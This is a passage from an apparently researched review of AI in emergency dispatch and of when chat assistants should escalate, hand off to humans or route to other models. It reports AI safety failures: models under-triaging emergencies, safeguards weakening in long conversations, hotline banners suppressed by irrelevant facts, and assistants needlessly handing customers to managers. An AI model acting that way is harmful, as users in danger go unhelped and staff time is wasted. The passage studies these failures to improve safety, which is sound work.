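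The main result is barely statistically significant, with an odds ratio of 1.28 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63, p = 0.047). Some patients had no recorded vital signs, so Spangler and colleagues filled the gaps with several sets of plausible random values. They found that changing the random number generator's starting point could change whether the result was significant. They had also planned to include 1,500 situations but stopped early so that the study could go into a doctoral thesis. Stopping for that reason is less worrying than stopping because the results looked good, but it left the estimate less precise. The size of the effect is more reassuring than the p-value, since it is close to the five-point gain the team had predicted from pilot data.

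Some dispatchers seem to have repeated comparisons to try to see the ranking. The researchers excluded 350 comparisons because the dispatcher ran another one with the same patients before sending an ambulance. The software had hidden the ranking in 200 of these, more than chance would easily explain.

Dispatchers sent the ambulance to the model's top-ranked patient in 80.9% of cases when they could see the ranking, and in 54.0% when they could not. Seeing the ranking changed more than a quarter of decisions, but correct choices rose by only about 6 points because the model was only moderately accurate. The model gave more priority than dispatchers did to patients with breathing difficulty or an infection, and to old people with general complaints. Cases in the last group resemble the vague ones for which Oslo's dispatchers found their guideline least useful.

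The mark was red when the model was confident and orange when it was not. Red marks deserved more trust, since the top-ranked patient had the highest NEWS in 78.5% of red cases and 67.4% of orange ones. But dispatchers followed both about equally often (81.7% and 80.3%).

The trial did not establish why. Dispatchers may have misread the colours. Swedish ambulance crews use red and orange for grades of urgency, so a dispatcher could easily have taken an orange mark to mean a less sick patient instead of a less certain ranking. Dispatchers may also have had little other information to help them choose in the orange cases. If the model couldn't clearly distinguish two patients, the nurses may not have been able to either.

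### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

The Danish trial, reported in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021), tested alerts that dispatchers had not requested. Software transcribed emergency calls as they happened and recalculated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, the software randomly either showed an alert on the dispatcher's main screen or hid it. Dispatchers who accepted an alert were supposed to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor immediately.

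Over 16 months, the software processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 were for confirmed cardiac arrests that happened before the crew arrived. It detected more of these than the dispatchers did, but also raised many more false alarms.

| | Software | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.0% (about 944 arrests) | 77.5% (about 860 arrests) |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| False-alarm share | 82% | 44% |

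The main comparison covered 654 confirmed cardiac arrests that the software had flagged. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they did not, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Dispatchers who saw the alert were also no quicker to recognise the arrest, and they gave CPR instructions about as often as those who did not see it.

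One reason is that there was little room for improvement. The comparison included only arrests that the software caught, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those without help. Even if they had acted on every alert, the gain could have been only 9.5 percentage points, yet Blomberg and colleagues had sized their trial to detect a gain of 10. The counts are compatible with anything from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7, so a modest benefit remains possible.

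The alerts also seldom gave dispatchers correct information they didn't already have. Of the 2,661 alerts that the software hid, only 32 (about one in 83) were for arrests that were included in the analysis and that the dispatcher failed to recognise. A dispatcher who learns from experience that an alert is usually wrong, and usually redundant when it is right, has good reason to stop paying attention to it.

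Dispatchers who saw the alerts still missed 22 cardiac arrests that the software had correctly flagged. Blomberg and colleagues attribute this to a lack of compliance and say they should have trained the staff more. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the tool gave no reasons for its predictions. A dispatcher who had just heard that the patient was breathing could not tell which words had triggered the alert, or whether the software had recognised them correctly.

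The two trials also differed in the resources needed to follow the AI. The Swedish dispatchers requested the ranking when they had an ambulance to send to somebody, so following it used no extra resources. In Copenhagen, following an alert could mean sending a larger response, usually to someone not in cardiac arrest.

### What else researchers have tested

Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, searched for studies published between January 2021 and August 2026 and found 18. Only two, MADLAD and the Copenhagen trial, were randomised trials. Eleven built models from old records and tested them on data from the same setting. Two examined how existing cardiac-arrest software had performed, and three used simulated calls or written scenarios.

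None of the eleven model-building studies tested its model on independent data from elsewhere or checked calibration, meaning whether a predicted risk of 20% corresponds to one patient in five. Lee and colleagues rated all eleven studies and MADLAD at high risk of bias, and had "some concerns" about the Copenhagen trial.

Even when tested on past records, models did not always outperform people. In Singapore, one model reduced over-triage from 45.7% to 31.1% but raised under-triage from 6.7% to 8.1%. In Taiwan, another was slightly less accurate than dispatchers at identifying severe road injuries (75.0% against 76.8%). A follow-up study of the Copenhagen software found that the cardiac arrests it missed often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports of normal breathing or a language barrier. These problems also mislead human call-takers, so the software's second opinion is less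 independent than it may appear.

Only two of the 18 studies used a large language model for the main task. In one, GPT-4o mini chose the most urgent of four ambulance requests and agreed with paramedics 76.5% of the time, and 93.8% of the time when the paramedics were unanimous. The other used GPT-4o in simulated conversations between callers and dispatchers. Both models are several generations old, so these results don't reliably show what current models could do.

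The review excluded conference papers such as *InTriage* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which describes an advisory system for Singapore's ambulance service. The system transcribes calls in English, Chinese and Malay, suggests questions and recommends a priority. On recorded calls, it over-triaged and under-triaged less often than human call-takers. But it extracted the exact address only 63% of the time, and a correct priority is of little use without the right address.

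### Systems that answer the phone

Since autumn 2023, New Orleans has used AI to answer some 911 calls. The city gets 20 or more calls about each car crash, its 911 director says in Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls*, so a minor collision can occupy many call-takers at once. According to Orleans Parish Communication District's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026), the system answers only if every operator is busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash someone has already reported. It then asks whether the caller is ringing about that crash.

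Any answer other than "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a human. The system tells callers who say yes that the centre knows about the crash. It asks them to stay on the line if they were involved or have more information, and says they may hang up otherwise.

The district says its compliance team has audited the tool heavily, but the statement gives no error rate. The most likely failure is that a caller says yes and hangs up without mentioning something new, such as that a driver has since stopped breathing. The system relies on the caller to realise that the new information matters.

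Seoul began testing a broader system in July 2025. When its emergency lines are overloaded, a "callbot" can talk to up to 240 callers at once, ask what has happened and where, and pass urgent cases to dispatchers first, according to Smart City Korea (2025). During overloads, callers previously heard an automated holding message, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI to Handle 119 Emergency Calls Without Waiting*. The callbot therefore has to be better than a recorded message, a much lower standard than matching a dispatcher.

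Most American centres that let AI speak to callers have started with the non-emergency line, which takes calls about matters such as noise complaints and towed cars. Often the same staff answer that line and 911. Carey (2026) reports in *Survey* that 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating some kind of AI, based on a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. Salt Lake County's centre planned to start using an AI agent on 4 December 2026. The centre gets about 600,000 non-emergency calls a year, and officials say 70% are routine questions, according to KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*.

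The share of calls that these systems take off dispatchers' hands varies:

- In Monterey County, California, the AI resolved 2,920 of the 9,635 calls it received in April 2024 (30%) without a call-taker, according to NTIA's *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*, a US government fact sheet.
- In Halton, Ontario, it has answered more than 41,000 calls since October 2025 and handled just over 14% of them entirely by itself, according to Halton Regional Police Service's *SARA AI*.
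- In San Diego County, it diverted almost 20% of non-emergency calls from 911 dispatchers in its first week, according to Government Technology's *San Diego Sheriff Taps AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026). This figure includes calls that went to other staff.

Evidence that these systems save time is weak. On one Tuesday in March 2026, San Diego's non-emergency callers who needed a dispatcher waited an average of 128 seconds, compared with 211 seconds on the same day a year earlier, but a single day proves little. Kane's *Use of AI for Non-Emergency Call Diversion in PSAPs* reports that administrative calls in Arlington County, Virginia, fell by 22,167 between the first half of 2022 and the first half of 2024. But the county had also hired a contractor to handle towing notifications, previously one of the largest categories, so the AI was not responsible for the whole reduction.

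Centres have described some successful transfers of emergencies. In Volusia County, Florida, a caller reported a crash without injuries, but the system transferred the call to a 911 dispatcher when a passenger mentioned chest pains, according to ClickOrlando's *Isn't here to take your job* (2025). Snohomish County, near Seattle, introduced the same product during a severe storm. In the first 48 hours, it flagged 149 of roughly 2,500 non-emergency calls (6%) as possible emergencies and transferred them, according to Kim's *Snohomish County 911 among the first in the nation to use AI*. One caller's husband, who had an underlying health condition, was trapped in a chair lift between floors.

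These accounts don't include the number of emergencies the systems failed to transfer. Calculating Snohomish's sensitivity would require knowing how many of the 149 flagged calls, and how many of the other 2,350 or so, were real emergencies. San Diego records and transcribes every call, so its staff could review a sample of the calls that never reached a dispatcher for missed emergencies.

### Who may overrule whom

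Lee and colleagues recommend that dispatchers keep the final decision. Dispatchers had the final decision in MADLAD, and they overruled the displayed ranking in about 126 situations. Always following the ranking would have produced about 26 more correct choices overall.

Nearly all of that loss came from overruling red marks. Spangler and colleagues estimated that if the model had decided the high-confidence cases and dispatchers had decided the rest, the result would have been 71.8% correct, almost the same as the 72.2% for full compliance. This suggests that people should spend their time on the uncertain cases and have to state a reason for overruling a confident recommendation. But the estimate comes from an unplanned analysis of one trial, and NEWS does not measure everything that might make a patient's wait dangerous.

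If dispatchers in Copenhagen had acted on every alert, they would have recognised 54 more of the cardiac arrests in the analysis and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each extra arrest. That would be worthwhile if missing an arrest is more than 28 times as bad as a needless urgent run. It may well be, but the trial did not measure how many of those 54 patients would have survived with earlier recognition.

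The systems that speak to callers mostly avoid this conflict by allowing overrides in only one direction. The software can send a call to a human, but it is not supposed to keep one that might be an emergency. Halton's system also transfers callers whom it does not understand or who need a translator. In La Crosse County, Wisconsin, certain "hot words" send the caller to a 911 dispatcher, and anyone can ask for a human, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. The MPDS rule similarly gives call-takers much more freedom to exceed the script's recommended response than to reduce it.

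Such a rule is safe only if someone answers the transferred call promptly. In San Diego, callers join the queue for a dispatcher if they ask for one or if the AI cannot classify their call, so every needless transfer lengthens the wait.

### How narrow to start

The Swedish researchers limited the harm their model could do by restricting which patients to include. A nurse had already decided that every patient needed an ambulance, and none needed lights and sirens. A bad ranking could make someone wait longer, but it could not deny anyone an ambulance. But the trial therefore provides no evidence about the most urgent patients or those a nurse would refer elsewhere.

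New Orleans started with real 911 calls but gave its system only one question to ask. In *OPCD responds to article on use of AI*, director Fasold says the district will not extend the tool to other kinds of 911 call until it can ensure that the tool works. For about the first 30 days, Arlington County's software asked callers why they were calling, and staff grouped the answers. The county then automated one kind of request at a time, beginning with storm damage, for which it already had an online reporting page.

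A non-emergency phone number is a weaker safeguard because it depends on callers to judge their own urgency. The 149 flagged calls in Snohomish suggest that many people with serious problems call the non-emergency number, at least during a storm. A general-purpose assistant lacks even this separation between urgent and routine requests, but its operator can still limit what a new escalation feature does, for example by starting with one easily recognised situation and sending any unexpected reply to a human.

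## When in a conversation should an assistant escalate?

A call-taker usually sets a priority within the first few minutes, but an assistant may exchange dozens of messages with a user before anything suggests danger, and any of them can change the assessment of risk. On present evidence, the safest approach is to check every message for a few plain danger signs and judge everything else against the whole conversation. It should also be harder to lower the level of concern than to raise it.

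### Why one message is not enough

People often leave important facts out of their first message. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 people in the UK to decide what to do in made-up medical situations, most of them with help from a language model. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. A system that judged only the first message, or only the latest one, would have missed some of the symptoms.

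The same words can also mean different things depending on what came before. A question about how many tablets are in a packet is ordinary from most people, but not from someone who wrote an hour earlier that nobody would miss them.

An assistant can also respond to a warning sign when it first appears but fail to take it into account later. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as messages accumulate. In its example, ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but many messages later gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI did not say how often this happened.

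OpenAI later reported that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, harder conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. In May 2026, it announced further changes in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*. A model now writes short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT can use for a limited time, even in a new conversation. In internal tests on long conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others.

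OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. A score already above 95% cannot rise by half, so the two announcements must describe different tests or different models. Neither announcement shows how often the safeguards fail in ordinary long conversations.

Later messages can also be falsely reassuring. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave OpenAI's consumer health service 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. Half of the versions included another person's opinion, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious. In cases where two levels of urgency were acceptable, the recommendation shifted in 13.3% of responses with an added opinion and 3.3% of those without. But some of the opinions were false alarms, and only 21 of the 40 shifts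 were towards less urgent care. Bystanders' opinions can therefore sway the model's recommendations, but the study doesn't show that they mainly make them less urgent.

More worryingly, irrelevant facts could stop ChatGPT Health from showing its suicide-hotline banner. In one case, a 27-year-old had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only the symptoms, but in none of the 16 when it also included normal blood test results, which don't show that a suicidal person is safe.

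### A procedure for every turn

These failures, together with dispatch practice, suggest a procedure that an assistant could follow each time a user sends a message:

1. Check for signs that need action now, such as an overdose already taken or a person who is not breathing normally. If there is one, give the emergency advice or start the handoff before asking anything else.
2. If the picture is unclear, ask a few targeted questions, choosing only those whose answers could change what the assistant does.
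3. Assign a provisional level of urgency and record the facts behind it.
4. Reassess when something changes. This includes a new symptom, a contradiction, a question that the user has ignored and a return after a long gap.
5. Raise the level on reasonable suspicion, but lower it only for a stated reason that deals with the fact that raised it.

Nobody has tested the whole procedure in an assistant, so the case for it depends on its parts. The danger check resembles the three questions that English call-takers ask first. The provisional level determines which actions the assistant takes, and each action has its own threshold.

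The record should be separate from the conversation, so that the system can supply it to the model at every turn, even in a long conversation. OpenAI's safety summaries partly serve this purpose. They averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy in the company's own evaluations, so some contained errors. A wrong note could affect a user's later conversations, which is a good reason to let the notes expire.

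The stricter rule for lowering the level comes from MPDS. It is justified by the harm a missed emergency can cause. It doesn't depend on proof that people are good at raising levels, and the London overrides showed no measurable benefit. In an assistant, the reason for lowering a level has to address the original concern. If a user seemed to describe a plan to hurt someone, learning that the passage comes from their novel could justify lowering the level, but a cheerful next message couldn't. The user could be lying about the novel, so the record should show that the level was lowered on the user's word alone.

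Checking every message for danger makes a false alarm more likely as a conversation gets longer. If the check wrongly flags 1 in 100 harmless messages and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a conversation of *n* harmless messages is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10% for 10 messages and 40% for 50. If it wrongly flags only 1 in 1,000, the chance for 50 messages falls to about 5%.

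In practice, false alarms probably cluster, since a crime writer will trigger the same check repeatedly. Fewer conversations would then be affected, but the users in them would have a much worse time. If the escalation level rises easily and never falls, long conversations will also tend to end on high alert for no good reason. The list of signs that trigger immediate action should therefore be short, and an assistant needs both a workable way to lower the level and a rule against lowering it carelessly.

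### A headache in six turns

Suppose a user asks for help with a headache before a presentation, and the headache turns out to be dangerous. A severe headache that starts suddenly can mean bleeding around the brain, which needs emergency care. The table compares three ways of handling the same six messages.

The keyword rule escalates only when a message contains a listed term, such as "chest pain" or "slurred". Under model judgment, the model makes a new decision each time and keeps no record. The last policy follows the procedure above, using a fixed set of questions for headaches and a model to interpret the answers.

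| Turn | What the user writes | Keyword rule | Model judgment | Fixed questions plus judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Has a headache and wants it gone before the presentation | Ordinary reply | Suggests water, rest and a painkiller | Asks whether it began suddenly, and about head injury, weakness, confusion, and trouble speaking, seeing or walking |
| 2 | No injury or other symptoms, but it is very bad; which painkiller works fastest? | Ordinary reply | Compares painkillers | Notices that the user has not said how it began, and asks only that |
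| 3 | It hit so suddenly while lifting a box that the user had to sit down | Ordinary reply | Suggests seeing a doctor today if it does not ease | Tells the user to call emergency services now, and records "sudden and severe" |
| 4 | Neck feels stiff; are there any good stretches? | Ordinary reply | Suggests gentle stretches | Offers no stretches, and says the stiff neck is another reason to call |
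| 5 | A tablet has helped, and a friend says it is a migraine; back to the slides? | Ordinary reply | Accepts the explanation and edits the slides | Keeps the level, and asks whether the user has called |
| 6 | Speech has become slurred | Shows the emergency number | Tells the user to call emergency services | Repeats the instruction, and asks whether anyone is nearby to help |

The keyword rule escalates only at the sixth message because the user describes the most important fact in ordinary words. Adding "suddenly" and "stiff" to the list would catch this case but also many harmless ones. The existing rule would already escalate for a student writing an essay about slurred speech. A keyword rule is most useful as a backstop for phrases that are rarely used in harmless conversations, since it works the same way in the hundredth message as in the first.

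The model-judgment column shows one plausible failure, not what a good model would usually do. A strong model may well detect the danger at the third message, but detection can be inconsistent. In a study by Bean and colleagues, two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages. The model's advice to one was to lie down in a dark room, and its advice to the other was, correctly, to get emergency care.

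The fixed questions make the assistant less likely to overlook how the pain began, and the record keeps it from discounting the third message because of the fifth. The tablet and the friend's opinion may explain why the user feels better, but the pain still started suddenly. The table probably understates the benefit of asking, because in it the user mentions the sudden start in the third message under every policy. A direct question might bring out that fact sooner, and without one the user might never mention it.

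With this approach, most people with a headache would have to answer a question about danger signs they don't have, and they may find it irrelevant, as some NHS 111 callers found the questions they were asked. The assistant can limit the annoyance by listing the signs in one short message that also gives ordinary advice. As in dispatch, fixed questions will help less when the complaint is vague.

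### Do models ask, and do they reconsider?

The procedure works only if a model can recognize when it needs more information and can use what it learns. The evidence on both abilities is discouraging, although most of it comes from models that newer ones have replaced.

*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on patients' stories revealed in up to three stages. After each stage, the right response was to ask for more information, advise self-care, recommend a routine appointment or urge prompt care. When the right response was to ask, models given a simple instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented asked only 33.5% of the time. They often recommended care before they had enough information to choose it. GPT-5.5 helped to write the cases and also classified the answers, so some of the errors may reflect how it judged what counts as enough information.

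Newer models can also meet nearly all of a user's stated needs while missing many of the questions they should ask. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in conversations with simulated users. In medical consultations, it scored how much of each case's list of necessary enquiries the model covered. The best model scored 62 out of 100. GPT-6 Sol scored 41, even though it scored 98.5 for meeting the needs that patients had expressed.

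The user's manner mattered too. All 20 models covered more of the list, by an average of 7 points, with a well-informed patient who volunteered information than with a private, hurried one. An assistant that relies on users to mention what matters will serve private, hurried patients worse. Models may also ask about too few topics. In *ELICITED* (2026), which compared models acting as triage clinicians, most questions concerned the main complaint, the details of its symptoms, and pain. Fixed questions could ensure that a model also asks about medicines or past illness where these affect urgency.

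In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models change their assessment as a conversation continues. They gave six models progressively longer portions of nurse-patient conversations and asked for one of five urgency levels at each of five points. They measured agreement with the correct level using a weighted kappa, which penalises large errors more than small ones and has a maximum of 1.

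The models scored between 0.59 and 0.70 with the complete hospital record. With the conversations, they scored lower at every point, and reading more of the conversation did not reliably help. Deleting later parts made almost no difference, but deleting the opening complaint usually made the results worse. When the researchers moved the complaint to the end, the score recovered once the model reached it. The models therefore seem to depend on the complaint wherever it appears, not simply on whatever they read first.

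The models could find the relevant facts. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 picked out more danger signs in urgent cases than in mild ones, even without the opening complaint. But in the four models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the geometric mean probability of the correct level fell to between about a half and a sixth of its starting value by the end of the conversation. This fall doesn't show that the later facts misled the models in most cases, because a model that became more certain of the same wrong answers would show it too.

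In another test, the models and three experienced clinicians could choose when to commit to an urgency level. On the same 50 conversations, the clinicians waited longer and scored between 0.89 and 0.94, while the best model scored 0.295. The gap may be smaller with real patients, because a language model wrote these conversations from records with a known urgency level and may have made the clues unusually clear. But the clinicians' scores show that the conversations contained enough information to decide.

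Prompting the models to plan, or turning on their reasoning mode, slightly helped two small models and made the other four worse, so telling a model to keep an open mind is unlikely to be enough. An assistant could instead ask a separate model at each turn whether any new fact changes the recorded level, but Srirag and colleagues did not test this.

### Emergencies that chatbots missed

The best-known figure on missed emergencies comes from Ramaswamy and colleagues' test of ChatGPT Health. The service under-triaged emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%), advising patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. The 64 responses came from four cases covering only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which acids build up in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The service missed no emergencies in 128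 responses to a separate set of textbook cases, such as stroke and anaphylaxis.

The figure therefore doesn't measure how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, but the model's explanations help show where it went wrong. In the asthma case, it found the relevant fact but gave it too little weight, as in Srirag's experiments. It recognised a blood test result as an early sign of respiratory failure, then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

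The test made ChatGPT Health choose one of four letters and did not allow it to ask questions. A reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), tested six other models on the same cases and varied the format. The table shows the results for the four emergency cases.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
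|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21% |

All the errors in the third row were one level too low. The answers typically told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to an emergency department if, for example, a ketone test was high. The judges counted only the main recommendation, not the condition attached to it. A doctor who checked two of these answers considered them safe and appropriate, but two is a very small sample and the doctor co-wrote the paper.

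In an earlier version of the reply, the researchers argued that more natural conversation restored the models' performance. They withdrew that general claim after repeating the test with the original cases, where patient-style wording and free-text answers slightly lowered overall accuracy. Their narrower conclusion, that the format strongly affects the measured error rate, is well supported. It doesn't show that the models are safe, because some emergencies still got insufficiently urgent advice in every format.

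Across all 60 cases, 60% of the patient-style free-text answers made escalation depend on information the model had not been given, and 37% included a direct question to the patient. Fraile Navarro and colleagues regard such an answer as the first turn of a conversation that the test cuts short, and they want future tests to include scripted answers to the model's questions. This criticism is fair, but a conditional answer also leaves the last step of triage to the patient, who must have a meter, understand the number and act on it. A direct question keeps the decision with the assistant, but does not protect a user who closes the window before answering. When the possible danger is serious, a short reply should probably include both the question and the one condition that means "go now".

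The experiment by Bean and colleagues shows how much worse the results can be when the last step depends on the user. Working alone from the full description, the models named a relevant medical condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%, which was no more often than a control group who used a search engine or whatever else they liked. The people using the models also tended to underestimate the urgency.

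The models in that study, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are now old, and the participants were only imagining that they were ill. But lack of medical knowledge was not the main problem, since the models mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds to three quarters of the conversations and many participants then left it out of their answers. When an assistant escalates, it should therefore give one clear instruction and check that the user has understood it, instead of placing the warning among several possible explanations.

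More recent models miss fewer emergencies in some tests. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a study of respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. Each figure comes from only 50 responses. The three models over-triaged between 5% and 7% of all cases, so the models that missed more emergencies still raised about as many false alarms.

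A model's stated confidence is a poor basis for deciding when to escalate. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots expressed high confidence in 95.6% of their ratings, including their ratings of all 23 emergencies they under-triaged. A system that called in a human only when the model expressed less than high confidence would have missed all 23 of those emergencies.

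### Handing over too readily

The opposite error, over-triage, is also common. ChatGPT Health recommended more care than necessary in 64.8% of its responses to non-urgent cases. It usually suggested a scheduled doctor's appointment instead of home care, and it never sent these patients to an emergency department. The rate was 34% when the case included findings such as test results and 95% when it described only symptoms and history. Most users don't have test results, so the higher rate is closer to their situation. One unnecessary appointment does little harm, but millions would put a heavy load on doctors.

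Customer service provides more direct evidence about needless handoffs to people. In one part of *PersonaChatBench*, assistants had to follow a company's written policy while talking to simulated customers with different habits, including one kind who always wanted to know the reason for an outcome. When the policy required the assistant to approve the request and close the case, 14 models handed this customer to a manager in 179 of 574 conversations (31.2%), compared with 3.8% for a neutral customer. Of the 179 handoffs, 152 were scored as wrong endings. Only the first failure in a conversation was recorded, so some of the other 27 may have failed at an earlier step.

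The models had usually made the right decision before handing the conversation over. In a typical case, the assistant found that the company had removed a service by mistake and restored it, and the customer then asked why the mistake had occurred. The records showed only that it was an error. Most models replied that they could not see a cause and offered to bring in a manager, who might not have known the cause either. Deng and colleagues followed one such case across all 20 models. Three answered from the record and closed the case, while 17 handed it over.

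An assistant should distinguish a question it can't answer from a decision that only a human can make. Otherwise, the most curious or persistent users will take up the most staff time, whether or not they need help. Customers who worried about risk also drew extra handoffs in 21.1% of conversations, and those who wanted more options did so in 14.1%.

A higher threshold for handoffs would not solve the whole problem, because another simulated customer caused the opposite error by giving up as soon as the assistant refused a request. In 34 of the cases, the policy required the assistant to follow a refusal by taking a callback number and notifying a manager. Wrong endings in those cases rose from 0.7% with the neutral customer to 25.0% with this one, because the customer left before the assistant had finished. To prevent this, the assistant should start any required handoff in the same message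 as the refusal, without waiting to see whether the user objects.

These customers were language models, usually GPT-6 Luna, so the percentages may not carry over to real people. When Bean and colleagues replaced their human participants with simulated ones, the simulated users did better, and their results only weakly matched those of the humans. The comparison between customers is more reliable than the exact rates, because the 14 models faced the same cases each time.

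*From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a redesigned support assistant that Airbnb has tested on real users. Previously, a single model decided what to do and wrote the reply, so it could tell a user that an agent would be able to help even though it had not decided to transfer them. In the new design, one model makes the decisions, and to escalate it must select an explicit action with a reason code. A smaller model then writes the reply and cannot start a handoff itself.

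The company randomly assigned 1,328 users to the old system and 1,346 to the new one.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Replies offering to connect the user to a human | 9.56% | 2.49% |
| Replies sending the user to a human on request | 5.60% | 3.08% |
| Actual handoffs | 8.56% | 8.20% |

After the redesign made escalation a separate action, offers to transfer users to a human fell by about three quarters, while handoffs barely changed. Many of the old offers had evidently not led to handoffs. Requests for a human may have fallen partly because users who do not see an offer are less likely to ask. The redesign also changed the models' prompts and training, but the researchers attribute the fall in offers to this separation. They saw the same fall when they ran both systems on identical past messages.

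Zhao and colleagues, who work for Airbnb, take the steady number of handoffs as evidence that the new system does not leave people without help. This evidence is weak, because the number could stay the same if the system stopped transferring some people who needed a human and started transferring others who did not. Reviewers who examined conversations before the wider launch also listed missed reasons to escalate among the most common errors.

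Airbnb has other protections against missed escalations. Separate detectors send sensitive safety topics to a human regardless of the main model's output, users can ask for a person at any point, and staff follow up on flagged conversations afterwards. Airbnb accepts more false alarms so that its safety detector catches as many cases as possible, but it does not publish the miss rate. Sensitive topics other than general safety concerns arise in fewer than 1 in 1,000 turns, so even Airbnb's own estimates of how many it misses are imprecise.

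## When should a conversation be passed to a different model?

The model that receives a message may not be the best one to answer it. An operator can route the message to a stronger model because the question is hard, or to a different one because the first model's answer could do harm. Routing to a stronger model is worthwhile when the better answer is worth the extra cost and delay. Routing for safety is worthwhile only while another model handles the topic more safely than the default. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, have described their safety routing in some detail, but their announcements include little about how often it goes wrong or how much it helps.

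### Routing to save money

One common scheme, called a cascade, tries a cheap model first and calls a stronger one if a check suggests that the cheap answer isn't good enough. Suppose the cheap model costs 1 per case, the strong one costs 10, and the check passes on 20% of cases. Every case costs 1 and a fifth of them cost another 10, so the average cost is

1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3,

compared with 10 for using the strong model every time. The cascade remains cheaper until it passes on 90% of cases. A router that picks one model in advance never pays for both, which lowers the average to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8, but it has to guess how hard a question is before any model has tried it. FrugalGPT, a research system from 2023, used a cascade, and RouteLLM, from 2024, chose in advance.

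The average cost is the same whether or not the check passes on the right cases. If the cheap model gets 20 answers in 100 wrong and the check catches exactly those, the strong model has a chance to correct them all. If the check picks 20 cases of which only 5 are wrong, the average cost is still 3, but 15 wrong answers reach users. An operator who reports only the savings leaves out these missed errors, which are the equivalent of under-triage. The check also needs a better basis than the cheap model's stated confidence, because chatbots in the psychiatric test stated high confidence on every emergency they under-triaged.

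Switching models in the middle of a conversation costs more than this arithmetic suggests. Providers cache the processed text of a conversation so that the model doesn't have to process the whole history again at every turn. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* explains that each model has its own cache, so the new model has to process the conversation from scratch, and writing to a cache costs more than reading from it. Anthropic refunds the difference when its own safety checks cause the switch. An operator who switches models to save money would normally have to pay that difference, which grows with the length of the conversation.

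The largest public trial of automatic routing increased the use of expensive models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began choosing between a fast chat model and a slower reasoning model that works through a problem before answering. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, the share of free users who used reasoning rose from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. These figures count users rather than messages, but if messages had shifted in the same proportions and reasoning cost ten times as much, the average cost per message would have risen by about half for free users and nearly doubled for Plus subscribers.

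OpenAI later withdrew the router for free users and those on its $5 plan, who now get the fast model by default. The Decoder argues that people have learned to expect fast answers and that OpenAI should have taught them when a slow one is better. A slower answer may be better for a hard research question, but someone who wants a recipe converted to grams only loses time by waiting for one. A router is meant to distinguish between these requests, but no published figure shows how often OpenAI's did.

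Companies also switch users to a different model to ration computing power. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two ways of doing this. Since March 2026, OpenAI has moved paying users who reach their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking to a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini. Its coding tool, Codex, instead began offering users a smaller model in November 2025 once they had used 90% of their five-hour allowance, which let them decide whether their remaining work needed the better one.

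### Two opposite safety designs

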